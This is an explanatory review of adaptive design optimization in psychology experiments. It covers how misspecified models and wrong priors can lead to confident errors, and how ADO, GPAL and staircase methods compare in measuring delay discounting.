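The two-interval example makes the consequences easy to calculate. Model A predicts recall with probability 0.6 at the short interval and 0.3 at the long one, and model B predicts 0.5 and 0.1. Now suppose that neither model is right, and that the participant's true recall rates are 0.5 at the short interval and 0.2 at the long one. B is exactly right at the short interval. At the long interval, the truth is halfway between the two predictions. In natural logarithms, the KL divergences are:

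| Interval | True recall | Divergence from the truth to A | Divergence from the truth to B | Average change in the log odds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 toward B |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.019 toward A |
| Both, equally often | | 0.0231 | 0.0222 | 0.001 toward B |

A is closer than B to the true process at the long interval. B is closer at the short interval and slightly closer over both intervals together, so a researcher who wants the better account of forgetting at both should prefer B. But the predictions of A and B have not changed, so ADO still tests the long interval on every trial. After 500 trials, the typical odds are about 11,000 to 1 in favor of A.

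Other designs would lead to different conclusions about the same participant. The table assumes equal starting probabilities. The typical odds are medians, and the last two columns give the approximate share of experiments in which each model ends with a probability above 0.99.

| Design of 500 trials | Typical final odds | A above 0.99 | B above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long (ADO's choice) | 11,000 to 1 for A | 65% | 12% |
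| Half short, half long | 1.5 to 1 for B | 29% | 32% |
| All short | 27,000 to 1 for B | under 0.1% | 89% |

Bayes' rule works correctly in all three experiments. Each posterior converges toward the candidate nearest the true process, but nearness is measured over a different set of stimuli in each experiment. A does better as the share of long-interval trials grows, and is favored once that share passes about 52 percent.

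The experiment would also contain signs that both models are wrong. A predicts about 150 recalled words in 500 long-interval trials, give or take 10, and B predicts about 50, but the participant recalls about 100. Each long-interval trial also adds only about an eighth of the 0.154 it would add to the log odds if A were true. Abdulsamad and colleagues warn about this shortfall. A researcher who noticed these signs would still not know that B fits perfectly at the short interval, because ADO never tested that interval.

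### How far a single experiment can stray

The odds in a single experiment can be far from the median. In the example, the log odds in favor of A after 500 long-interval trials average 9.3, with a standard deviation of 12. In about one experiment in eight, B ends up with a probability above 0.99, even though A is the nearest candidate for the stimuli tested. It takes about 4,000 trials to bring the chance of this below 1 percent. The even split is no safer. About six in ten experiments with that design also end with a probability above 0.99 for one of the models, and which one depends almost entirely on chance.

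Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem because Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often give near certainty to conflicting conclusions. They also used a fair coin. One model puts the probability of heads at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, so they are equally wrong and the tosses contain no information favoring either. Yet after 1,000 tosses, one of the models has a posterior probability above 0.99 in 73 percent of data sets.

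When Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, that model became slightly less wrong than its rival and would eventually be favored. With 1,000 tosses, however, the worse model received more than 99 percent of the probability in 14.8 percent of data sets. The chance of such an error stayed above 1 percent until there were more than 11,000 tosses. They write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable." They found strong support for the worse model only when the truth lay between the two candidates. When both were too low or both too high, as with 0.4 and 0.42, the better one was favored.

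In Sun's mixtures, the truth may well lie between the candidates. A mixture with about equal weight on the two functions is about equally close to both, so single experiments could end with strong support for either model. The abstract's finding that support for the power model rose with its weight in the mixture fits the theory, but it does not show how often a single simulated experiment chose the worse candidate.

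The candidates' assumptions about noise also matter. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the measurements are centered on zero and the models disagree only about whether the mean is positive or negative, so they are again equally wrong or equally right. When both models assume less random variation than there is, each model's posterior probability tends toward 0 or 1. The human forgetting experiments may have had this problem, since their models ignored differences between participants. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports similar behavior in well-known applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large differences.

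### When Sun's result should carry over

Sun's result should hold when the same candidate is nearest at every delay that ADO might choose. The choice of delays then affects how fast the posterior converges, but not which candidate it converges on. A mixture that is almost entirely a power function meets this condition, since the power model can match it closely at every delay. In such cases, ADO should need fewer trials than a random design.

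The result should also hold when ADO happens to concentrate on the stimuli the researcher cares about. If only the long interval mattered in the example, A would be the right answer, and ADO would reach it in fewer trials than the even split.

ADO can mislead when one candidate is closer to the true process for some stimuli and its rival is closer for others, because the candidate that does better on the stimuli ADO selects may do worse elsewhere. Human forgetting could easily be such a case, since the best-fitting function in the survey by Radvansky and colleagues varied with the length of the delay. Separately, if the candidates differ only slightly in their divergence from the true process, an experiment of a few hundred trials may favor the wrong one even with the right set of stimuli.

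Forcing some variety into the stimuli, as Valentin and his coauthors suggest, is a partial safeguard. Suppose the experiment in the example spends 400 trials on the long interval and 100 on the short one. The log odds are a sum over trials, so they can be split by interval. Typically, the long-interval trials favor A by about 1,750 to 1 and the short-interval trials favor B by about 8 to 1. The combined odds still favor A, by about 230 to 1, but the disagreement between the intervals gives the researcher a reason to doubt that result. With free parameters the split is less clean, because the responses at one interval also change what each model predicts at the other.

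## A correct model with a wrong prior

In Sun's simulations, the true process was not among the candidate models. An experimenter can also include the right model but give its parameters the wrong prior. For example, people may forget along a power curve, as one candidate assumes, but the prior favors slow forgetting and the participants forget fast. In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman and colleagues studied how ADO behaves in this case. According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), statisticians began studying decades ago how wrong inputs affect Bayesian conclusions, but have done much less work on how those inputs affect the choice of experiment.

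### The prior's two roles

ADO uses the prior twice. It first serves as the starting point for Bayes' rule, where a rough prior does little harm if there are enough responses. ADO also uses it to predict responses when scoring stimuli, and there a prior that misdescribes the participants can lead ADO to choose the wrong stimuli.

Sloman and colleagues compare the experimenter's prior with the population prior, the true distribution of parameter values among the people tested. They call the experimenter's prior informative if it matches the population prior and misinformative if it doesn't. By this definition, most priors that statisticians call uninformative are misinformative. A prior that is flat over parameter values rarely spreads its predictions over many kinds of behavior. In the exponential model, for example, flat priors from 0 to 1 on both a and b seem neutral but predict an average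 recall rate of only 5 percent after 10 seconds.

ADO's score averages KL divergences using the forecast response probabilities, here called p₁. The average divergence that participants actually produce uses their real response probabilities, p₀:

Score: U(d) = Σ p₁(y | d) D(posterior ‖ prior)

Actual: U¹(d) = Σ p₀(y | d) D(posterior ‖ prior)

Sloman and colleagues split the actual figure into three parts: the entropy of the participants' responses; what they call surprisal, the KL divergence between those responses and the forecast; and hindsight, which measures how well the updated distribution accounts for what participants did. Surprisal is high when the prior is badly wrong, so a bad prior can make the actual figure larger.

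Their example is a test with multiple-choice questions, in which the probability of a correct answer is

p = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(−2.72(θ − x)))

Here θ is the examinee's ability, x is the difficulty of the question, and 0.2 is the success rate from guessing. The experimenter's prior for θ is a normal distribution centered on 0. If the examinees' abilities center on 2, they get about 95 percent of questions of difficulty 0 right, so each answer is nearly predictable and the estimate moves much less than ADO forecast. If their abilities center on −2, they get about a quarter right, mostly by guessing, and the estimate moves much more than forecast. The extra movement did not help in simulations, where the estimates approached the true abilities at about the same rate in both groups.

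### Estimating parameters

The simulated tests had 31 trials and 31 difficulty levels, evenly spaced from −3 to 3. A fixed design presented every level once in random order, while ADO could repeat or skip levels. Each combination of design, population and prior had 1,000 simulated examinees. Sloman and colleagues measured success by the log posterior probability of each examinee's true ability, averaged over examinees. They plotted the results as curves and gave no table of error sizes, so it is easier to see which method did better than by how much.

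One set of simulations kept the prior centered on 0 and moved the population. Another used a population centered on 2 and compared the correct prior with two priors centered on 0, one of them wider. A third centered both the population and the prior on 0 but made the prior too narrow or too wide. ADO beat the fixed design in all three sets, and its final estimates with a wrong prior were better than the fixed design's with the correct one. Among wrong priors, estimates generally reached the true ability faster with the wide one, because it left more probability on unexpected values.

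The researchers then turned to memory, with the power model known to be right and its a and b unknown. The fixed design tested delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 21, 35, 59 and 99 seconds, ten times each. ADO also had 100 trials but could use any whole number of seconds from 0 to 100. There were two populations, one in which most people had a high b (fast forgetting) and one in which most had a low b. Sloman and colleagues tried four priors on each:

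| Prior | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flat | Same as the population |
| Swapped | Flat | That of the other population |
| Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Varied curves | Mean 0.67 | Mean 0.2 |

The last prior spreads its probability over forgetting curves that look as different as possible. The study simulated 100 participants for each combination of design, population and prior, for a total of 1,600.

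ADO again beat the fixed design for every population and prior, but the prior now mattered more than the design. The fixed design with the correct prior generally did better than ADO with the swapped or varied-curves prior. The flat prior ended up nearly as good as the correct one, partly because the populations chosen had true distributions that were not far from flat.

Sloman and colleagues conclude that ADO outperforms other sequential designs under a wrong prior, but they compared it only with a fixed set of stimuli in random order. In the memory simulations, ADO could also choose from ten times as many delays, which may account for some of its advantage. The item-response result does not have this problem because both designs used the same questions.

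### Choosing between models

When the goal was to choose between models, a wrong prior could make ADO do worse than the fixed design. Sloman and colleagues used the power and exponential models, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and two priors for the parameters. The flat prior gave equal weight to every a and b between 0 and 1 in both models. The varied-curves prior favored higher values of a and much lower values of b, with a mean b of 0.2 in the power model and about 0.012 in the exponential. They drew each simulated participant's true parameters from one of these two priors, so each prior was correct for half of the participants and wrong for the other half. The simulation again had 1,600 participants, 100 for each combination of design, population, prior and true model.

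With the correct prior, the probability of the true model rose steadily, and faster under ADO. With the wrong prior, the evidence at first favored the wrong model, and ADO made this worse. When participants came from the flat population but the analysis used the varied-curves prior, the wrong conclusion could last for at least 80 trials, which is longer than many real experiments.

The average recall rates that the two priors forecast show how this happens:

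| Delay (seconds) | Flat: power | Flat: exponential | Varied curves: power | Varied curves: exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

At every delay in the table, the power model predicts more recall than the exponential under the flat prior and less under the varied-curves prior. A recalled word is therefore evidence for the power model under the flat prior and for the exponential under the varied-curves prior.

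Suppose the experimenter uses the flat prior, but the participants come from the varied-curves population and forget exponentially. ADO's first test is at a delay of about 50 seconds, where the expected information gain is highest, at 0.04 bits. These participants recall the word 41 percent of the time. When they do, the odds shift by a factor of about 12 toward the power model, which is wrong. When they forget it, the odds shift by a factor of only 1.1 toward the exponential model. On average, the first response lowers the log probability of the true model by 1.08 bits. At a delay of one second, the average loss would be only 0.05 bits. The loss is larger with ADO because it selects the delay where the forecasts differ most, and here those forecasts are wrong.

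The parameter distributions adapt quickly, but the odds remain 12 to 1 against the exponential model. After one recalled word at 50 seconds, the exponential model's forecast for that delay jumps from 0.01 to 0.33, and the power model's rises to 0.34. A second test at that delay would provide almost no evidence about which model is right, so the exponential model has to make up the deficit at other delays.

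Sloman and colleagues found that recovery was quicker with the flat prior than with the varied-curves prior. They suggest that a flat prior may respond faster to surprises, but note that the two conditions also differed in their populations. The priors alone may explain the difference. The varied-curves prior gives a probability of about 0.0002 to an exponential b above 0.1, where 90 percent of the exponential forgetters in the flat population lie. The flat prior fits the varied-curves population less badly, because it gives a probability of 10 percent to values below 0.1, where nearly all of that population lies.

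How poorly ADO appears to perform also depends on the scoring method. Averaging log probabilities heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, and ADO tends to produce more extreme probabilities than the fixed design. When Sloman and colleagues averaged plain probabilities instead, ADO compared better. The appropriate average depends on how much worse it is to be confidently wrong than mildly wrong.

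### Why the two goals differ

*Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) gives a general explanation. A nuisance parameter is an unknown that affects the responses but does not interest the researcher. In model choice, every model's a and b are nuisance parameters.

When the researcher wants to know all the parameters, one response changes the log probability of the true value θ* by an average of

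D( p(y | θ*, d) ‖ p(y | d) )

This is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Whatever the prior, the average response raises the log probability of the true value, provided the prior gives that value some probability. In model choice, let Q be the participant's real response distribution and m* the true model. The average change in the log probability of m* is

D( Q ‖ p(y | d) ) − D( Q ‖ p(y | m*, d) )

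This is negative whenever the true model's forecast, averaged over a wrong parameter prior, is farther from the participant's behavior than the combined forecast of all the models. The loss of 1.08 bits is an example.

The same thing can happen when a researcher wants to estimate only some of a model's parameters. In the 2023 paper, a measurement equals θx₁ + ψx₂ plus noise, and the researcher cares only about θ. If ψ is large but the prior assumes it is small, the researcher concludes from large measurements that θ is large. Setting x₁ to zero would reveal ψ, but if the prior treats θ and ψ as independent, such a measurement scores zero on the first trial because by itself it gives no information about θ. So a researcher with a limited number of trials has to decide how many to use for estimating ψ.

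### Practical advice and its limits

For parameter estimation, Sloman and colleagues recommend a prior that is flat over parameter values unless the experimenter has good information about the population. This advice is weakest for short experiments, where a correct prior helps most and where researchers most want to use ADO.

They have no comparable recommendation for model choice, because a prior that is flat over parameters still implies particular predictions for each model. One option is to estimate the parameters before comparing the models. A 2016 study of delay discounting by Cavagnaro and colleagues did this, using 60 of the 80 trials in each session for estimation. That is too many when each trial is, for example, an unpleasant medical test.

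Another option is to estimate how parameters vary across earlier participants and use that as the prior for later ones, as Kim, Pitt and colleagues did in *A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2014). The 2009 forgetting experiment did not estimate this variation. The hierarchical method, however, gives later participants a different prior from earlier ones, which may be unfair in an educational test.

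Scoring stimuli by the information they give about the model and its parameters together did not reliably fix the problem. Sloman and colleagues repeated the model-choice simulations with this score, which the statistician David Borth proposed in 1975, and it seemed to help in the flat population but make matters worse in the varied-curves population. They also suggest adding the entropy of the forecast responses to ADO's score, so that ADO would test more stimuli whose outcomes are uncertain. They did not test this, and it could favor stimuli that make people guess, since those outcomes are uncertain too.

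Go and Isaac's robust information gain (2022) guards against wrong priors with little extra computation, according to the project page *Robust and Decision-Focused BOED*. It is designed for wrong priors on the quantity of interest, and Sloman and colleagues note that it would need an extension to handle nuisance parameters.

The most practical suggestion is to simulate ADO, before testing anyone, on several populations that differ from the prior and check whether it still finds the true model. This shows how much error a design can tolerate, but only for the populations the researcher simulated. The 2024 study does not establish when to expect a misleading prior or how large the error will be, and it assumes that each participant's parameters stay constant throughout the session.

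### More data can correct a prior but not add a model

A wrong prior gives the true parameter values too little probability, but more than zero, so the responses can still raise that probability. In a long experiment, the prior changes the evidence for a model by a nearly constant factor. For a participant who forgets exponentially with b = 0.012, a flat prior on b lowers the evidence for the exponential model by a factor of about 30 compared with the correct prior, and the factor is about the same after 1,000 trials as after 10,000. The evidence from the responses keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs this factor and favors the exponential model.

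Extra trials do not help in this way when the true model is missing, because the posterior converges to the candidate closest to the truth on the stimuli tested. In the earlier two-interval example, the typical odds after ADO's 500 trials were 11,000 to 1 for model A, even though A is the slightly worse account of the two intervals together. Doubling the number of trials would square those odds to about 120 million to 1.

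The line between a wrong prior and a wrong model is not always sharp. If the prior allows b only between 0 and 1 and a participant's true b is 1.5, the power model has the right formula but can never fit that person. Even when data can correct a wrong prior, it can take a very long time. Sloman and colleagues proved that some processes interfere so strongly through their nuisance parameters that no finite amount of data is enough.

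ADO's success at estimation under a wrong prior is not evidence that it copes when the true model is missing from the candidates, because the guarantee that an average response favors the true parameter value requires that a true value exists. Sloman and colleagues exclude this case from their study and cite earlier simulations in which random designs gave better estimates than ADO because the model was wrong. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that under misspecification, the designs ranked most informative can amplify bias and lead to confident errors.

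Extra estimation trials can correct a wrong prior, but they only make a wrong model fit as well as it can. For wrong models, Tang and Sloman, in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, propose a score that rewards stimuli for being representative and for not amplifying the model's errors, as well as for being informative. Reanalyzing the data under several priors can show whether the preferred model depends on the prior. Even if it doesn't, the true model may still be missing, because all the priors cover the same list of candidates.

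## Delay discounting with and without an assumed curve

The psychologists who developed ADO tested delay discounting with real participants and found that none of the models on their list was good enough. They then built a method that needs no list. A typical test offers a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, such as $400 today or $800 in a year. A person's choices show how fast rewards lose value for them as the wait grows. Many studies link steep discounting to addiction and other clinical problems, so a short, accurate test would be useful in clinics as well as laboratories.

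### Six curves

Most theories write the present value of an amount A, delivered after a delay t, as

V = A × D(t)

D(t) is the discount factor. It equals 1 when there is no delay and shrinks as the delay grows, and the theories disagree about the shape of the decline. Doyle's *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models* (2013) covers more than twenty formulas, though most belong to a smaller number of families. Cavagnaro and four colleagues (2016), in *On the functional form of temporal discounting*, used ADO to compare six:

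| Model | Discount factor D(t) | Impatience as the delay grows |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−rt) | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + kt) | Falls |
| Hyperboloid | 1 / (1 + kt)^s | Falls |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | βδ^t for any t above 0 | Falls once, right after the present |
| Double exponential | ωe^(−rt) + (1 − ω)e^(−qt) | Falls toward the slower of two rates |
| Constant sensitivity | e^(−(rt)^s) | Falls if s is below 1, rises if s is above 1 |

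Impatience here means the share of a reward's remaining value that each further day of waiting removes. *Variable time preference*, by He and colleagues, gives the standard example of falling impatience. A person may prefer $10 now to $12 tomorrow, yet prefer $12 in 366 days to $10 in 365. The exponential model rules this out because each extra day removes the same share of the value. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.3 per day has both preferences. For that person, $12 tomorrow is worth $9.23 today, less than the $10. A year from now, one more day removes only about 0.3 percent of the value, far less than the 20 percent gained by waiting.

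*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* explains the constant sensitivity model as exponential discounting on a distorted time scale, with the delay raised to the power s. When s is below 1, the model treats long delays as shorter than they are, and when s is above 1, it treats them as longer.

The next table applies four of these curves to $800. I set each one so that a one-year delay halves the reward's value.

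| Curve | $800 in a month | $800 in a year | $800 in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $755 | $400 | $25 |
| Hyperbolic | $738 | $400 | $133 |
| Constant sensitivity, s = 0.5 | $655 | $400 | $170 |
| Constant sensitivity, s = 1.5 | $787 | $400 | Under $1 |

A discount curve also needs a rule for noisy choices. The usual rule sets the probability of waiting to 1 / (1 + e^(ε(V_now − V_later))), where ε is a free parameter that is higher for people who choose more consistently.

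### No curve for everyone

Cavagnaro and his coauthors first compared ADO with several non-adaptive designs in simulation. They then tested people, using most of each session to estimate parameters before switching ADO to separating the models. No single model was best overall, and each of the six was inadequate in some way for the full range of behavior across participants. They concluded that a general model of discounting must allow for both decreasing and increasing impatience.

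Of the six models, only constant sensitivity can produce both decreasing and increasing impatience. But it assumes that each person's impatience changes in the same direction across all delays, so it can't describe someone who becomes less impatient over the first few months and more impatient after that.

Economists had reached a similar view by other means. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Non-hyperbolic time inconsistency*, pointed out that hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic curves cannot describe increasing or very strongly decreasing impatience. They argued that the problem is worst in data from individuals, because averaging over a group hides the minority whom the curves do not fit. In a 2007 experiment by Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt, 24 percent of participants showed increasing impatience. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon (2013), in *Sign-dependence in intertemporal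 choice*, concluded from their data that a discount function should be flexible enough to allow for increasing impatience.

The 2016 conclusion is about the group, so it doesn't show how badly ADO was misspecified for any one person. If every participant followed one of the six curves, but not all the same one, no single model would describe everyone, but the candidate set would still contain the right model for each person. If some participants followed none of the six, one of the models would still have ranked first for each of them.

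The leading model could be misleading for an increasingly impatient person if the candidate set had left out constant sensitivity. The person in the last row of the table values $800 in a month at $787 and $800 in five years at under $1. The hyperbolic curve is far off at five years, and the exponential curve is closer. The quasi-hyperbolic and double exponential models both include the exponential as a special case, but they can hardly improve on it here. Because the Bayes factor penalizes their extra flexibility, it would probably favor the exponential model, and the experimenter would report constant impatience in someone whose impatience rises steeply.

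### Replacing the list with a surface

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2019), mostly from the same Ohio State laboratory, cited the 2016 result as a reason to model delay discounting without assuming a formula. Their method, described in *Modeling Delay Discounting using Gaussian Process with Active Learning*, is Gaussian process with active learning (GPAL).

Every question in their task offers some amount now or $800 later. The amount runs from $10 to $790 in steps of $10, and the delay takes 48 values between one day and ten years, which makes 3,792 possible questions. For each combination of amount and delay, GPAL estimates the probability that the person would wait for the $800. These probabilities form a surface over the two variables. GPAL allows any reasonably smooth surface, whereas a hyperbolic model allows only those that some pair of k and ε can produce.

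A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such surfaces. It gives every question x an underlying score f(x), and the scores of any group of questions follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how closely the scores of two questions go together:

K(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The variance σ² controls how far scores stray from their mean, and the length scale ℓ controls how smoothly they vary. The correlation between scores is 0.61 at one length scale apart and only 0.01 at three. Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Finding that one score equals 1 raises the estimate one length scale away to 0.61 and lowers the variance there to 0.63, but hardly changes the estimate three length scales away. GPAL can therefore use an answer about $400 now against $800 in a year to estimate answers to similar questions, but estimating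 distant ones requires separate data.

People give only yes-or-no answers, so GPAL never observes a score directly. It converts scores to probabilities with the normal curve (a score of 0 means a 50 percent chance of waiting, and a score of 1 means 84 percent) and uses an approximation to update the scores after each answer. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. GPAL starts with "virtual anchors", made-up answers in the regions where everybody would choose alike. For instance, almost anyone would take $790 now over $800 in ten years. The anchors discourage GPAL from asking such questions and give it a starting point.
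2. It scores every question on the map by how informative the answer should be.
3. It asks the question with the highest score.
4. It updates the surface and moves the anchors back wherever it has just asked a question nearby. Then it returns to step 2.

The information score has the same form as expected information gain in ADO, with the unknown surface f in place of the unknown model:

I(f;Y|d) = H(Y|d) − E[H(Y|f,d)]

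Suppose GPAL assigns a person a 50 percent chance of waiting on one question, with no uncertainty about that figure. The answer would give no information about the chance of waiting, so the question scores zero. On another question, GPAL assigns equal probability to a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of waiting. The forecast is again 50 percent, but the answer would be strong evidence about which chance is right, so the question scores 0.53 bits.

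GPAL still assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during the session, and its kernel favors very smooth surfaces, so it will round off a sharp step. No discounting formula limits which designs GPAL tests, but GPAL does not compare theories and has no parameter k for psychologists to interpret. Chang and his coauthors suggest the area under the estimated surface as a substitute for k, and in their data the two correlated positively.

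GPAL was first tested on a simulated hyperbolic discounter with 10 percent noise in the answers. At trial 10, the anchors still strongly influenced the shape of the estimate. The estimate was reasonably close within 20 trials and then got somewhat worse, probably because of the noise.

### Thirty people, two methods

Chang and his coauthors then tested 30 undergraduates with both GPAL and ADO, in random order. Their ADO assumed a single hyperbolic curve and chose questions to estimate its parameters. They ran each method twice on each person to check whether its results were consistent.

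Chang and his coauthors measured disagreement as the mean squared difference between the surfaces from the two runs. The average was 0.026 for ADO and 0.047 for GPAL, or typical gaps of about 16 and 22 percentage points in the probability of waiting. ADO also stabilized sooner, at around trial 20 compared with trial 30 for GPAL. They expected both results because the hyperbolic assumption lets ADO infer more from each answer.

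But several people got very different results from the two ADO runs. All of them were more consistent under GPAL, and this tended to happen when a hyperbolic curve fit GPAL's surface poorly.

The dollar table suggests why. The person with constant sensitivity and s = 0.5 values $800 at $655 if it comes in a month and at $170 if it comes in five years. A hyperbolic curve through the one-month value has a k of 2.7 per year, while one through the five-year value has a k of 0.74 per year. Each k is correct at its own delay, but no single k is correct at both. Two adaptive runs that drift to different delays will therefore give different values of k, even if the person's preferences haven't changed.

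GPAL's inconsistent cases came mostly from shifts at the extremes of the map, where participants also tended to answer less consistently. Answers to questions at the extremes have a large effect on GPAL's surface, whereas ADO uses the hyperbolic formula to fill in those regions.

The averages also need careful interpretation, because a rigid model can give similar predictions from run to run even if they are inaccurate. A model that predicted a 50 percent chance of waiting for every question would have an error of exactly zero between runs. ADO's error is lower partly because its model can produce only a limited range of surfaces.

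GPAL also had more data than ADO. Each GPAL run had 50 trials. The stated total of 120 trials implies that ADO's two runs split 20 trials between them, although ADO's estimates level off near trial 20, which suggests that each run had 20. In either case, GPAL had at least two and a half times as many trials per run.

### A repeatable estimate

The strongest evidence for ADO in delay discounting is a large reliability study, *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, which Woo-Young Ahn and colleagues published in 2020. It also used ADO with a single hyperbolic curve, and compared it with a staircase method. For each of seven delays, from one week to ten years, the staircase starts with a choice between $400 now and $800 later. After every choice, the staircase makes the rejected option more attractive, by smaller and smaller amounts.

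The study measured reliability with the concordance correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when two runs give every person the same value. It compared estimates of the logarithm of k:

| Participants | Number | ADO | Staircase | Trials for ADO to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit | 58 | 0.961 | 0.903 | 7 |
| Students, second visit | 58 | 0.982 | 0.946 | 6 |
| Patients with a substance use disorder | 35 | 0.973 | 0.892 | 11 |
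| Online workers | 808 | 0.965 | Not used | 11 |

The staircase needed at least 27 trials to reach a reliability of 0.9. These figures compare two runs in the same visit. Between visits about a month apart, ADO's reliability was around 0.8, and the staircase's was lower and more erratic. The other parameter, which measures how consistently a person chooses, was much less reliable than k, and Ahn and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the difference.

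A short test that reproduces people's scores this well is valuable, particularly for ranking people or tracking a patient over time. But reliability only measures how consistent a test's results are, and a test that assumes the wrong curve can be very consistent. If ADO tests the person with s = 0.5 mostly at delays near five years in both runs, both estimates of k will be about 0.74. The fitted curve then values $800 in a month at $753, when the person would accept anything above $655 now. For every immediate offer between those two amounts, the model predicts that the person will wait, but the person will usually take the offer. A third run at the same delays would give the same k and the same error.

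This is a realistic risk because ADO returns to the same questions. Ahn and colleagues report that it often narrows to a small region of the map, sometimes in fewer than ten trials, and that the region is often very similar across sessions or visits. They added easy questions to relieve the repetition.

Their experiment with patients accidentally provides an example. They capped k at 0.1 for the first 15 patients, and some estimates hit the cap. They then raised the cap to 1, and no later patient reached it. With the lower cap, a patient whose true k was well above 0.1 would get an estimate of about 0.1 in every run, which is repeatable but wrong. The reliability figures were much the same with or without these patients, so reliability alone would not have exposed the problem.

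The exclusion rule may also make the hyperbolic curve look better than it is. Ahn and colleagues dropped participants whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the 808 online workers, because these people seemed to choose very inconsistently. Someone with steady preferences that no hyperbolic curve fits would also look inconsistent under a hyperbolic model, and so might have been removed. Ahn and colleagues also published the results with everyone included.

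If two noisy tests measure the same quantity and their errors are independent, their correlation should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the students, this gives an expected correlation between ADO and staircase estimates of 0.93 at the first visit and 0.96 at the second. The four correlations that Ahn and colleagues report between the two methods are all lower, ranging from 0.73 to 0.90.

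They attribute the gap to noise in the staircase, whose estimates were three to five times less precise. But the calculation already accounts for that noise, because it lowers the staircase's own reliability. Another possible explanation is that people remember their earlier answers to a method's questions and repeat them, which would inflate that method's reliability. The two methods may also be fitting different parts of a curve that isn't hyperbolic, since the staircase covers all seven delays while ADO concentrates on a few.

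Ahn and colleagues write that they cannot say whether ADO's estimates are closest to people's "true internal states," and they require a model that fits choices well. They also cite the statistical result that the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate, but this result holds only if the model is right.

A value of k can fit every choice a person makes without describing how they decide. If someone's valuation averages many exponential discounters whose rates follow an exponential distribution, the resulting discount function is exactly 1 / (1 + kt). *Rats exhibit similar biases* uses this relation to build such a model. He and colleagues make the related argument that exponential discounting with a randomly varying rate can mimic hyperbolic choices. In either case, an experiment could measure k very reliably even though no hyperbolic process produced the choices.

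Reliable scores may also be poor predictors of behavior outside the test. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, 181 online workers took several discounting tests that did not use ADO. The tests were decently reliable, both immediately and a month later, but predicted behavior poorly. This problem is separate from assuming a wrong curve, since even a perfectly measured discount rate might have little to do with self-control.

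### Predicting the other method's questions

A better way to test a curve is to use it to predict answers to questions that the method used to fit it did not choose. If the hyperbolic model is right, a k estimated from one set of questions should predict answers to any other set as well as the noise in the person's choices allows. If the model is wrong, the new questions may fall where the fitted curve is inaccurate.

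In the 2019 experiment, Chang and colleagues used each person's ADO model to predict the choices that person made in the GPAL sessions, and each GPAL model to predict the choices from the ADO sessions. The ADO models predicted 49.99 percent of the choices correctly, no better than chance, and the GPAL models predicted 56.53 percent.

The result is weaker evidence against the hyperbolic curve than it seems, because both methods select questions for which their predictions are uncertain, and the person tends to find these questions hard too. If someone has a 50 percent chance of choosing to wait, even the true model would predict that choice correctly only half the time. The better GPAL is at finding such questions, the lower the best possible score for any model on them. The hyperbolic model would be right nearly every time on ordinary questions, such as $10 now or $800 tomorrow.

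The comparison was also uneven. The two models predicted answers to different questions, and one set may have been easier. Adaptive methods start with broad questions and move toward hard ones, so ADO's shorter sessions probably contained a larger share of broad questions. This would have helped GPAL, as would the larger number of answers used to estimate each GPAL surface.

GPAL's 56.53 percent accuracy on choices from the ADO sessions is probably not luck. With about 20 ADO questions for each of 30 people, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are related. The choices therefore probably had some structure that GPAL could predict, but a hyperbolic model with the same number of answers might have predicted it too.

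A fair comparison would give the two methods equal numbers of trials and test both on the same held-out set of randomly chosen questions. Asking some of these questions twice would show how well any model could do. If a person had a 70 percent chance of giving one particular answer to each question, their two answers would agree 58 percent of the time, and the best possible model would predict 70 percent of the answers correctly. A score of 57 percent would then be poor, but it would be as good as one could hope for if the person repeated their earlier answers only half the time.

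### Choices that run backward

GPAL's most interesting finding is that some participants behaved in a way that none of the six curves allows. Under all six, raising the immediate amount or lengthening the delay can only make a person less likely to wait, but some participants' surfaces rose where the curves require them to fall. For example, a person might take $300 now but turn down $400 now to wait for the same $800.

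An ADO experiment with the six curves would be unlikely to find this pattern. All six predict a steady decline, so ADO would have no basis for choosing questions that test for a reversal. If a few odd answers turned up, every model would account for them as noise.

A flexible method can also produce bumps that are only noise, and Chang and his coauthors acknowledge that GPAL can be too sensitive when answers are sparse. They therefore gave the people with backward patterns five more questions in the regions where the surface sloped the wrong way. If the bumps had been noise, most of these people should have corrected the pattern in their new answers. About a quarter did, and the rest answered as they had before. Several participants also showed the same two patterns.

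Five questions is a small number, and the paper does not define how many answers counted as confirmation. *Robust Autonomous Adaptive Experimentation* (Pitt, 2021), the laboratory's final report to its funder, describes one such participant both as violating a basic axiom of rational choice and as "inconsistent when the options are extreme." These descriptions have different implications, because inconsistency at the extremes could come from confusion or boredom, while a repeatable reversal would need a new theory.

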